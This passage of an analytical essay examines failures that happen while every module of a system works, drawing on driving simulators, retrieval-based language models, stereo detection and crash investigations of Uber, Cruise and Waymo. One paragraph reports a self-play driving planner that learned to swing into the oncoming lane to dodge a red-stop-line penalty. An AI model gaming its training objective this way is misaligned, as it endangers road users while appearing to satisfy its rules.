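When a hazard appears, perception either detects it at once or overlooks it for an average of 0.8 to 3 seconds, depending on the state. The policy then responds, and its response may fail and cause an accident. Popov and colleagues took these delays from their earlier work. They assumed the probability of overlooking a hazard and the policy's failure rates, and tried several values for each. They note that even their higher value for perception, one overlooked hazard in 1,000, is probably very optimistic.

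The table gives the probability of at least one accident in 9,100 hours of driving, or just over a year nonstop. It shows the worst run with imperfect perception and the worst run with an imperfect policy.

| Perception | Policy when perception works | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| Overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | Perfect | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Perfect | Fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour | 0.012 | just over 0.02 |

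If perception is the only module, the last row gives R* for a 9,100-hour mission. A serious accident is 12 times as likely with a faulty policy and perfect perception as with a perfect policy and faulty perception. Popov and colleagues describe the gap as two orders of magnitude, but by their own figures it is little more than one.

Failures with correct perception dominate because perception is correct almost all the time. Let q be the probability of overlooking a hazard, a the accident rate per hour after prompt detection and b the rate after late detection. If hazards last about equally long in both cases, the average accident rate while the car faces a hazard is roughly

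(1 − q) × a + q × b

In one run, Popov and colleagues set q to 10⁻⁵, a to 10⁻⁶ and b to 10⁻³. Late detection makes an accident a thousand times more likely, but late detection is so rare that it adds only 1% to the total accident probability. Across ten runs with different values of q and b, the accident probabilities fell into two groups, one for each value of a, and varied very little within each group.

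The two inputs have different units, so this does not show that policies are more dangerous than perception in real cars. The perception input is a probability of failure per hazard, while the policy input is a failure rate per hour. If a hazard lasts four seconds, a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour amounts to a probability of about one in 100 million per hazard. The model's perception therefore fails about 100,000 times as often per hazard as its policy.

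The policy still causes more accidents because the model defines every policy failure as an accident, whereas the car nearly always recovers from an overlooked hazard. In the runs with imperfect perception and a perfect policy, and in the ten runs above, no accident can happen while the hazard is still overlooked. If one overlooked hazard in 100 led to a crash instead, overlooking one hazard in 1,000 would cause a crash at one hazard in 100,000. That is about a thousand times the policy's contribution, so overlooked hazards would then cause more accidents than the policy.

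Counting the policy as a second module would move all the accidents in the last row into the module sum and make R* zero. That zero is an assumption, because Popov and colleagues deliberately leave out accidents that even perfect automation could not avoid. The model shows how R can dominate the bound when perception is good and which rates a developer most needs to know, but it does not supply those rates. Popov and colleagues recommend it for early design decisions, because once there is enough data to estimate all its parameters precisely, the same data would give a more precise accident rate directly.

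### Simulated planners that know the true state of the road

Driving simulators provide failure counts for actual software. Many researchers train planners on the simulator's own record of the road instead of camera images. Such a planner has perfect perception, so if perception is the only module, every failure counts towards R*.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a planner over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving among copies of itself, without human data. They report that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or about 150,000 hours, between incidents in simulation. Mobileye's target of 10 million hours between failures is about 65 times higher.

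The figure also depends heavily on the other traffic. The other cars in that test ran the same planner. On Waymax, a simulator based on short scenes that Waymo recorded on real roads, a simple car-following program controlled the other vehicles, and the same planner collided in 0.43% of scenes. The scenes last about nine seconds, so this is equivalent to a collision every 35 minutes. The test itself probably causes some of these collisions, and perhaps many, because the simulated car collides in 0.61% of scenes when it follows the path that the human driver actually took. Even so, the same planner with perfect perception has collision rates in the two tests that differ by a factor of more than 200,000, so a value of R* means little unless the input distribution is also given.

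Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners by a similar method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. Their better planner collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes. They examined 56 failures on Waymax and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The car drives too close to the road edge and hits it | 18% |
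| The car turns away from the edge too sharply and its rear end hits it | 14% |
| A vehicle ahead or from the side brakes and the car hits it | 14% |
| The car leaves too little room when passing another vehicle | 13% |
| The car moves into another vehicle's lane | 11% |
| Another vehicle appears directly in front of the car or inside it | 20% |
| Other | 10% |

A fifth of these failures come from faults in the simulation that no planner could avoid. Most of the rest are ordinary driving errors. Better perception would not prevent them, because the planner already had the position of every object.

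In tests in the CARLA simulator, Sisask and colleagues found that the planner had learned to drive around red stop lines by swinging into the oncoming lane. Training penalised it for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. They attributed 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this behaviour. Most of the others came from a difference between the rule used in training and CARLA's own rule, under which a car can commit a violation even if it crossed the line before the light turned red.

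The planner had also learned to rely on others to cooperate. In 63 staged encounters at junctions and roundabouts, no cars collided. But when Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the planner, a different car gave way in only one encounter, so there was no sign that the planner used the lines. When a pedestrian walked over a crossing, the planner drove across in front of them in 15% of tests. Testing only the detectors would reveal none of these problems.

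Other recent planners also fail with correct inputs:

- Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, tested a planner on 36 CARLA routes, each one to two kilometres long and containing between 5 and 21 dangerous situations. It completed 82% of the route distance on average and scored 64 out of 100 once the score included penalties for collisions and other violations. The same method scored about 91 on recordings of everyday traffic.
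- *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports at-fault collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of scenes chosen for dense interaction, such as merging and turning across traffic. A likely cause is that such interactions were sparse in the short scenes used for training.
- *CounterPlay* (2026) started from a self-play planner that still had trouble yielding and finishing on time after 100 billion training steps. More training of the same kind brought limited gains. A method that went back to the moments before a failure and searched for a different driving style raised scores by nearly 8 points.

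These numbers are much too high for a real car, but most of the tests deliberately use difficult scenes. The numbers are useful mainly for identifying causes. Clipping a kerb or driving around a stop line is within the engineers' control, unlike the exploding tyre in the 2016 paper. *CounterPlay* reduced some of its planner's failures by changing the training.

An experimenter also has to check whether the planner caused each collision. *AETHER* (2026) compared four planners in traffic that replayed recorded vehicles and in traffic that reacted to the car. With replayed traffic, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded vehicle hit the planner's car from behind when it was no longer where the original car had been. In 656 matched runs, reactive traffic cut the collisions that were not the planner's fault from 195 to 9. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose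 from 113 to 139, a change within sampling error. Attributing every collision in replayed traffic to the planner would therefore overestimate R* by a large factor. *AETHER* did not test whether the reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

### Language models that already have the right text

In systems that answer questions from documents, R can be measured without a simulator. A retrieval module searches a collection for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write the answer. Retrieval works if the passages contain enough information to answer the question, so R is the probability that the system fails when they do.

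Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, measured this by sorting questions. People labelled 115 deliberately difficult questions according to whether the accompanying text was sufficient to answer them, without looking at the official answers. The text was sufficient for 54.8% of the questions, and the models still made mistakes on those. The table gives R for two definitions of system failure:

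| Model | R if declining to answer is a failure | R if only a wrong answer is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 28.6% | 25.4% |

The definition matters most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which usually declined to answer when it did not give the right answer. Each figure is based on about 63 questions, so the 95% interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong-answer rate of 14.3% runs from about 8% to 25%.

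The same data can be used to test the bound on a real system. Retrieval failed to return sufficient text for 45.2% of the questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, if anything but a correct answer counts as a failure, R is 15.9%, so the direct ceiling is 61.1%. The actual failure rate was 49.6%, because the model still answered some questions correctly without sufficient text. If only wrong answers count, the failure rate drops to 26.1%, but the ceiling drops only to 59.5%. The gap widens because the model often declined to answer when retrieval failed, and the bound counts those retrieval failures even though they didn't lead to wrong answers.

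Joren and colleagues also used a language model to label larger question sets. Where the labeling model judged the text sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered between 67.5% and 89.1% of questions correctly, depending on the set. Some of the apparent errors came from official answers that contradicted the text. In others, Gemini had all the facts but failed to combine them or do the arithmetic. Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause of many others, so these larger samples give only a rough estimate of R.

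These models date from 2024. Newer measurements show that R can be large or small, depending on the model and on how much work remains after retrieval. *Co-LMLM* (2026) tested a small language model that looks up facts while it writes and only has to repeat the right fact once it has found it. In a sample of 100 simple factual questions, the model made 45 errors, only one of which followed a correct lookup.

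A model has more opportunities to err on questions that require it to connect several facts. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) examined 2,758 answers that did not match the official ones and found that in 1,510 cases (55%) the system had read every paragraph it needed. Some of the 1,510 were correct answers in different words. This percentage is the earlier s, the share of failures that occur with the module working, and not R. Reading the missing paragraphs could therefore have repaired at most 45% of the recorded errors.

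The causes also vary. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), the most common failure among four small models was producing text with no meaningful connection to the supplied passage, which accounted for 61% to 100% of each model's errors. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), leading models still made many errors when given the right medical case report. They often did a different task from the one asked, for example by adding treatments beyond the one described in the report.

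*VELD-QA* (2026) shows that supplying perfect module outputs can hide part of R. It tested models on questions about long documents, first with only the pages that contain the answer and then with three pages chosen by a retrieval module. Even when the three pages included every page needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 percentage points lower than with the correct pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, apparently because of the extra pages.

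The retrieval module worked in all these cases if its job is to include every necessary page. An experimenter who supplied only the correct pages would have underestimated Gemini 2.5 Pro's R by about 20 points. The difference was 1.9 to 4.2 points for the Claude models tested and GPT-6 Astra, so the size of this bias depends on how well the rest of the system tolerates imperfect input.

Tests of planners in simulation have the same problem. Jaeger and colleagues note that a real perception system could provide the inputs their planner uses, but less accurately. A competing rule-based planner scored 73 on their CARLA routes, while theirs scored 64, but the rule-based planner was also told in advance which type of dangerous situation was coming, and no existing perception system provides that information. Sisask and colleagues call perfect observation a more fundamental limitation of their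 work, because real detections contain errors and walls hide some objects. A planner with perfect inputs may therefore fail less often than the same planner with detectors that meet their specifications. An experimenter can reduce this bias by adding errors to the supplied outputs, up to the permitted tolerance.

### Improvements that make the system worse

The bound also does not imply that a better module always makes a better system. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found a counterexample in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. Its first module estimates disparity, the shift in an object's position between the left and right images, which is larger for nearby objects. The system converts the disparities into a three-dimensional map of points, in which separate modules look for cars and pedestrians.

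Wu and colleagues replaced the disparity module with one trained on a different measure of error, which lowered the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors on the new module's output. One car detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and the matching pedestrian detector's fell from 34.4 to 27.6.

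The two scores probably fell for different reasons. The new disparity module was better for nearby objects and worse for distant ones, and most cars in the data were far away. The pedestrian test included only people within 20 metres, where the new module was more accurate, but the detector was also trained on distant pedestrians. Their point maps had become noisier, which seems to have made the shape of a person harder to learn. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new module raised the pedestrian score from 30.5 to 34.2.

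When given the true disparities, as in the other substitution experiments, the car detector scored 68.1 and the pedestrian detector 55.2. These scores were far higher than with either disparity module, even though a small improvement in disparity accuracy had made detection worse. They were still well below 100, so much of the error would remain even with a perfect first module.

The captioning system had similar problems. In one picture of a teddy bear, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses that it produced a caption about a person instead, which was worse than the original. Modules trained on flawed inputs can come to depend on the flaws. Wu and colleagues give an artificial example in which two modules make opposite errors that cancel out, so repairing one of them harms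 the result.

None of this contradicts the bound, which is only an upper limit on the failure probability. Suppose a depth module fails on 50 inputs in a million, 10 of those failures lead to a collision, and another 5 collisions happen with all modules working. The car collides on 15 inputs in a million, and the bound is about 55. Now suppose a new module replaces it and fails on only 40 inputs in a million, but 20 of those failures lead to a collision. The bound falls to about 45 and still holds, but the collision rate rises to 25 in a million.

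Reducing the upper bound proves an improvement only if the new bound is below the old system's actual failure probability. Showing this requires a new estimate of R. Defining module failure more carefully can also help. An average disparity error hides the loss of accuracy at long range, which a separate failure rate for distant objects would have revealed before anyone retrained a detector.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

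All these experiments measure failures that happen often enough to be counted. *TrajWAM* (2026) evaluated a driving model on 220 simulated routes and recorded 166 successes, which gives a 95% interval of 69% to 81% for the success rate. That is precise enough to compare research systems, but even success on all 220 routes would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1.4%.

Simulators can run many more trials than road tests can, and experimenters can make rare events more frequent. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) studied a simulated car that must brake when the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. They reversed the design of the substitution experiments, making the detector's errors random and everything after detection predictable. The car crashes only if the detector misses the vehicle many times in a row,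 and 10,000 ordinary simulations produced no crash.

They then used importance sampling, which draws the errors from an artificial distribution where misses are common and weights each run according to how likely it would have been under the real one. When they adapted the artificial distribution in stages, 52 of 100 runs ended in a crash, and the weighted estimate of the crash probability was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of almost 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Cruder sampling distributions produced crashes in about three quarters of runs but gave estimates between 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻⁴³. An estimate can therefore be poor even when crashes are frequent in the simulator, because the runs may miss the most likely ways to crash.

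The estimate is also only as accurate as the model of the detector. Innes and Ramamoorthy based their model on features such as a vehicle's distance, type and visibility, and acknowledge that it leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. Fog could make the detector miss the same vehicle in every frame, and the true crash probability would then be far higher than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

An experimenter could estimate R* with the same technique by keeping perception correct and making other dangers more common, such as sudden braking by the car ahead or a loss of grip. To weight the runs correctly, the experimenter must know how often each danger occurs on real roads. The simulator must also include each danger, because one without burst tyres or burning vehicles will record no accidents from them, however many trials it runs.

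## Accident and field records of the causes that fall in the residual

Real roads present dangers that a simulator's builders did not think of, so accident reports and company records can reveal causes that no experiment would have produced. These sources rarely give a value for R, because investigators study single events and do not count the trips on which all modules worked. But they show what kinds of failure fall in R and whether anyone could have prevented them.

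### Six kinds of cause

A system can fail with all its modules working for at least six kinds of reason.

| Cause | Example | What a developer could change |
|---|---|---|
| A physical event outside every module's job | A tyre bursts at speed | Tyre checks, speed, control of the car after a burst |
| Another person's action | A driver swerves into a car that has traffic on all sides | Often little, sometimes the car's earlier speed or position |
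| A situation that no module has the job of handling | A vehicle is on fire beside a free lane | Add a module or extend a module's job |
| Modules that meet their specifications but interact badly | The detector may misplace a pedestrian by 50 cm, and the planner may pass within 40 cm | Make the tolerances fit together |
| A specification that asks for the wrong thing | A rule makes the car pull over after a collision, even with a person underneath | Rewrite the rule |
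| Operations or infrastructure around the car | Traffic lights lose power, and hundreds of cars ask remote staff for help at once | Staffing, and how often cars need help |

These kinds of cause overlap, and one accident can involve several. Another person's action is the whole cause only if no response by the car could have prevented the collision, and that depends on how far back one looks. A boxed-in car cannot avoid another car that swerves toward it, but it might have kept a gap open beside it by slowing down earlier.

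Bad interactions are hard to find by testing modules separately. In the table's example, the detector passes its test if it places pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and the planner passes if it keeps 40 cm away from the position it receives. The car can therefore hit a pedestrian even when both modules meet their test criteria.

### Accidents in which nothing is broken

Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight ran the 1986 experiment on independently written programs, has made such interactions central to her work on safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that reliable parts do not guarantee it. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a brief false signal from the landing legs as a touchdown and switched off the engines. The legs normally produced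 such a signal as they unfolded, high above the surface. In Leveson's account, the legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

R includes this kind of loss, so Leveson's argument does not contradict the inequality. But her argument is a reason not to assume that R is close to zero, especially for systems in which software connects many parts. Her evidence is mostly case histories, which show that such accidents happen but not how often.

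The division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is similar. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images, and ISO 21448 deals with functions that run as intended but are not good enough. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise ISO 21448, developers have to search for insufficiencies in the specification or implementation, and for the "triggering conditions" that turn them into dangerous behaviour. For example, a detector's weakness at night is an insufficiency, and a dark street is its triggering condition. If the risk is too high, developers improve components or restrict what the system may do, then repeat the analysis. After release, they have to monitor the fleet and check their earlier estimate of the remaining risk.

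This division does not match the one between the module sum and R. A detector that misses a pedestrian on a dark street has an insufficiency under ISO 21448, but it has also failed as a module if its job is to detect pedestrians. Whether an accident belongs in the module sum or in R therefore depends on the definition of a module failure. A narrow definition counts a module as failed only if it has a fault or departs from its design, which puts malfunctions in the module sum and all insufficiencies in R. A strict definition also counts a module as failed if its output is wrong for the actual road, which moves many insufficiencies into the module sum and leaves in R those that belong to no single module.

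### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used data from the car to reconstruct its behaviour. The automated driving system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

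| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
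| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two design rules explain the predictions. The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the record of her walking across the road. The software also assigned typical goals to some types of object, so it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary.

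A third rule suppressed braking for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her, so the rule applied. Uber had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

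Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Full braking at that moment would therefore have prevented the collision or, if the brakes took some time to respond, greatly reduced the impact speed from the actual 39 mph.

Under the narrow definition, every automated module worked, so the crash counts towards R. It involved both a bad interaction between the changing labels and the discarded positions, and a wrong specification. Under the strict definition, the crash counts towards the module sum, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

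If the human operator counts as a module, the crash belongs in the module sum under either definition. Her job was to watch the road and intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

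The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. In its simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

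### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. It stopped briefly, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. In an analysis included in a filing by Cruise (2024), the outside engineering firm Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident.

The woman had entered the crosswalk against a red signal and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan struck her at about 22 mph. The Cruise car had accurately tracked the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route, not with each other. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her. By then its tracking of her had become intermittent. It sent a braking command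 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified object ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The dragging had different causes. After an impact, a collision detector estimated which part of the car had been hit. The woman's body was mostly hidden from the lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, and the detector wrongly classified the impact as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a mislabelled edge on its map caused the software to reject the position. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which triggered a fallback mode.

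The narrow definition places the whole accident in R, apart from the map error if the map counts as a module with its own specification. Under the strict definition, the tracker and the collision detector also failed, so the accident belongs in the module sum. Correct outputs from these modules would still have left the planner with no way to anticipate a collision between two other road users, and would have left in place a rule for side impacts that let the car drive on after hitting someone.

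*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes another questionable specification. Several seconds before the accident, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. Its prediction module was right that she would be out of the way in time, but the car still acted wrongly, because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

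Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Exponent also differ in emphasis on whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that braking when the woman landed in the lane would have prevented contact. This is hard to reconcile with its summary, which says that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, two seconds earlier. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Koopman replies that a robotaxi has to respond sensibly to the vast majority of dangers that other people create, and that the car had seen enough to recognise this one. Some Cruise staff had dismissed the situation as an "insane hypothetical".

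The collision detector's failure rate would have been hard to measure beforehand from ordinary road data because, according to Cruise, this was the company's first accident with an injured pedestrian in more than five million miles. Staged impacts with dummies could have supplied examples, but only if someone had thought to test the case of a person whose body was almost hidden from the lidar.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, 2025

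On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote employee to confirm its choice before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

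The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 cars had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent.

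KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told the hearing it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. If each confirmation takes 30 seconds, the check is harmless for a single car. But if 1,500 cars request confirmation at once and all 70 operators are on duty, the last car waits about 11 minutes. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this delay.

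Waymo's account describes no fault in any car's modules. The cars recognised the dark signals, applied the right rule, requested confirmation and waited as designed. The stalls therefore count towards R under the narrow definition, and probably under the strict one too. They count towards the module sum only if remote assistance is a module required to answer within a set time. Even then, each operator might have handled every request promptly, like the Civil War messengers.

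Whether the stalls count as system failures depends on the definition. A definition limited to collisions excludes them, but someone waiting for the ambulance would probably consider them failures.

Such events also show a limit of the bound, which covers only the probability that a single trip fails. If 1,500 trips in a million end in a stall, that probability is the same whether the stalls are spread over a year or all happen on one evening, but stalls on one evening can block a city's emergency services. A developer would need a separate estimate of how likely many cars are to fail together.

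The power cut was outside Waymo's control, but the cars' dependence on confirmations was a design choice, which the company has since changed. Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

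### Waymo in freeway construction zones, 2026

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records these events and the recall of all 3,871 driving systems capable of driverless freeway travel. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that no collisions or injuries resulted.

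The recall report attributes the behaviour to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Failing to recognise the zone is a perception failure under the strict definition. If a car recognised the cones but prioritised avoiding another hazard, perception worked, and the problem was how the designers had ranked the dangers. That counts towards R unless some module was explicitly required to rank them correctly. The report does not break down the 13 entries by cause, so nobody can divide them between the two terms from the public record.

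Waymo's remedy addresses both explanations. New software is meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also slows the car when the car may already be inside one, which reduces the danger even if the other two changes fail. Waymo also improved its procedures for identifying planned closures and remotely helping cars that enter them.

### Crash rates and the causes behind them

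Published cases are a selected sample. Investigators and journalists concentrate on severe or unusual events, and companies decide how much of their data to release. Fleet statistics avoid some of this selection because they also cover routine driving. KQED reported that, at the time of the March hearing, Waymo said its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers over a comparable distance in San Francisco.

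A driving record is evidence about the whole car, so this one does not show how many of the 12 crashes count toward the module sum and how many toward the residual, R.

Counting the crashes that other people started would not show how many fall in the residual. If 9 of the 12 began with someone else's mistake, some of those nine might still involve a missed detection that kept the car from braking in time, and the other three might result from a bad specification. The Nissan driver started the Cruise accident, but the Cruise car dragged the woman on its own. In Tempe, the pedestrian crossed in front of an approaching car, but better software would probably have stopped the car in time. A car hit from behind may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist.

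To assign a crash to the module-failure term or the residual, an investigator has to compare each module's output with what was on the road. Exponent spent several days examining Cruise's recordings frame by frame, and the public version of its report leaves out much of the technical detail. Crash totals don't include this comparison, and they omit events without a collision, such as the stalls during the power cut and the 13 entries into construction zones.

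Even in a detailed investigation, investigators assign causes after the event, and their findings depend partly on what they set out to examine. Exponent looked for technical causes and concluded that it could not assign a single root cause to the accident. The NTSB also examined Uber's management and traced several contributing factors to the company's safety culture. After an accident, it is easy to name a job that some module should have had, but a developer who wants to estimate R before release has to define the modules' jobs without that knowledge.

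### Failures in teams of language-model agents

Failure records also exist for systems in which several language-model agents share a task, such as one agent writing a program and another checking it. Each agent can count as a module whose job is its assigned role. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of such systems running in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure.

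*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the three groups that the 14 kinds fall into. The first is system design failures, such as ambiguous specifications and unclear roles. The second is coordination failures, such as communication breakdowns and conflicting objectives. The third is checking failures, where nobody verifies the result or the verification is inadequate. Design and coordination failures can happen while every agent does what its role requires, and then they count towards R. An inadequate check is a module failure if some agent had the job of checking, but a missing check counts towards R if no agent had that job.

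Cemri and colleagues concluded that better language models alone would not remove all these failures, because even capable members can fail in a badly organised group. If they are right, improving the modules leaves part of R in place. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in an earlier version of the study, which covered five frameworks and 150 tasks, refining the agents' roles and how they worked together did not solve the problem by itself either. These experiments used the models of early 2025, so they do not show how often today's agents fail in this way.

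Splitting a task among agents also adds ways to fail that a single agent does not have. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites work from 2026 in which one agent with the same tools and information often matched or outperformed a team, at much lower cost. This weighs against the 2016 paper's case for modules, because although separate parts are easier to test, the connections between them also have to work.

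A larger and newer collection shows how slowly rare causes emerge. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. To see how much data the classification needed, it drew ten random samples at each of several sizes below the full set.

| Failed runs in the sample | Detailed labels found, on average |
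|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Fifty failures were enough to find all the broad and narrower categories. It took far more to find the last few detailed labels, which include poor information sharing between agents and misreading a tool's output. The last row reaches 100% by construction because the list contains only causes that occurred in the 3,211 runs. A robotaxi company hopes to have fewer than 50 serious failures, so its list of detailed causes is likely to be less complete.

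The labels are uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for such systems, found that failed runs often finish without an error signal, and that language models acting as judges can disagree about why the same run failed. These collections also classify only failures, so they can give the share of failures in each class but not R. Estimating R would also require the successful runs and a judgement of each agent's work in every run.

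### The burst tyre and the designer's control

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example, a burst tyre, clearly belongs in R, but people can partly control the risk. A fleet operator can replace worn tyres early and monitor their pressure, and engineers can add a module that slows the car and keeps it straight after a burst. Sharp debris would still destroy some tyres, but how often that leads to a collision depends partly on the car's design.

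Mobileye's 2017 paper leaves hardware failures to ISO 26262, but that standard covers only electrical and electronic systems, so someone has to address the risk of a burst tyre separately.

None of the four driving cases began with a sudden physical failure of the automated car. The NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor in Tempe, and Exponent found no relevant hardware failure in San Francisco. Uber and Waymo responded to their three cases by changing software or procedures, so much of what went wrong was within the companies' influence. The four cases do not show what share of all residual failures is avoidable, because investigators might learn little about automation from a crash after a burst tyre and never write a long report on it. Designers may also have no useful change to make after some collisions, such as those in which another driver swerves into a car that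 cannot move out of the way.

Before an accident, a cause that nobody has thought of can be as hard to prevent as an uncontrollable one. Once engineers know about it, they can assign a module to handle it, which moves the cause out of R. Uber's original software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions by design, so the resulting crash counted towards R under the narrow definition. After the change, the software was explicitly required to keep those positions. If it lost them in a later crash, that would be a module failure under either definition, and engineers could measure how often such failures occur.

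## Judgement experiments and risk forecasts on the causes left off a list

A developer who has neither measured R nor proved it small must rely on judgement to estimate how often unlisted causes will lead to a failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua made such a judgement in 2016 when they took R to be close to zero. Psychologists have tested similar judgements, mostly about everyday subjects such as cars that won't start, and have repeatedly found that people give unlisted causes too little weight.

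### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978. College students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh category covered all other problems. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each category caused.

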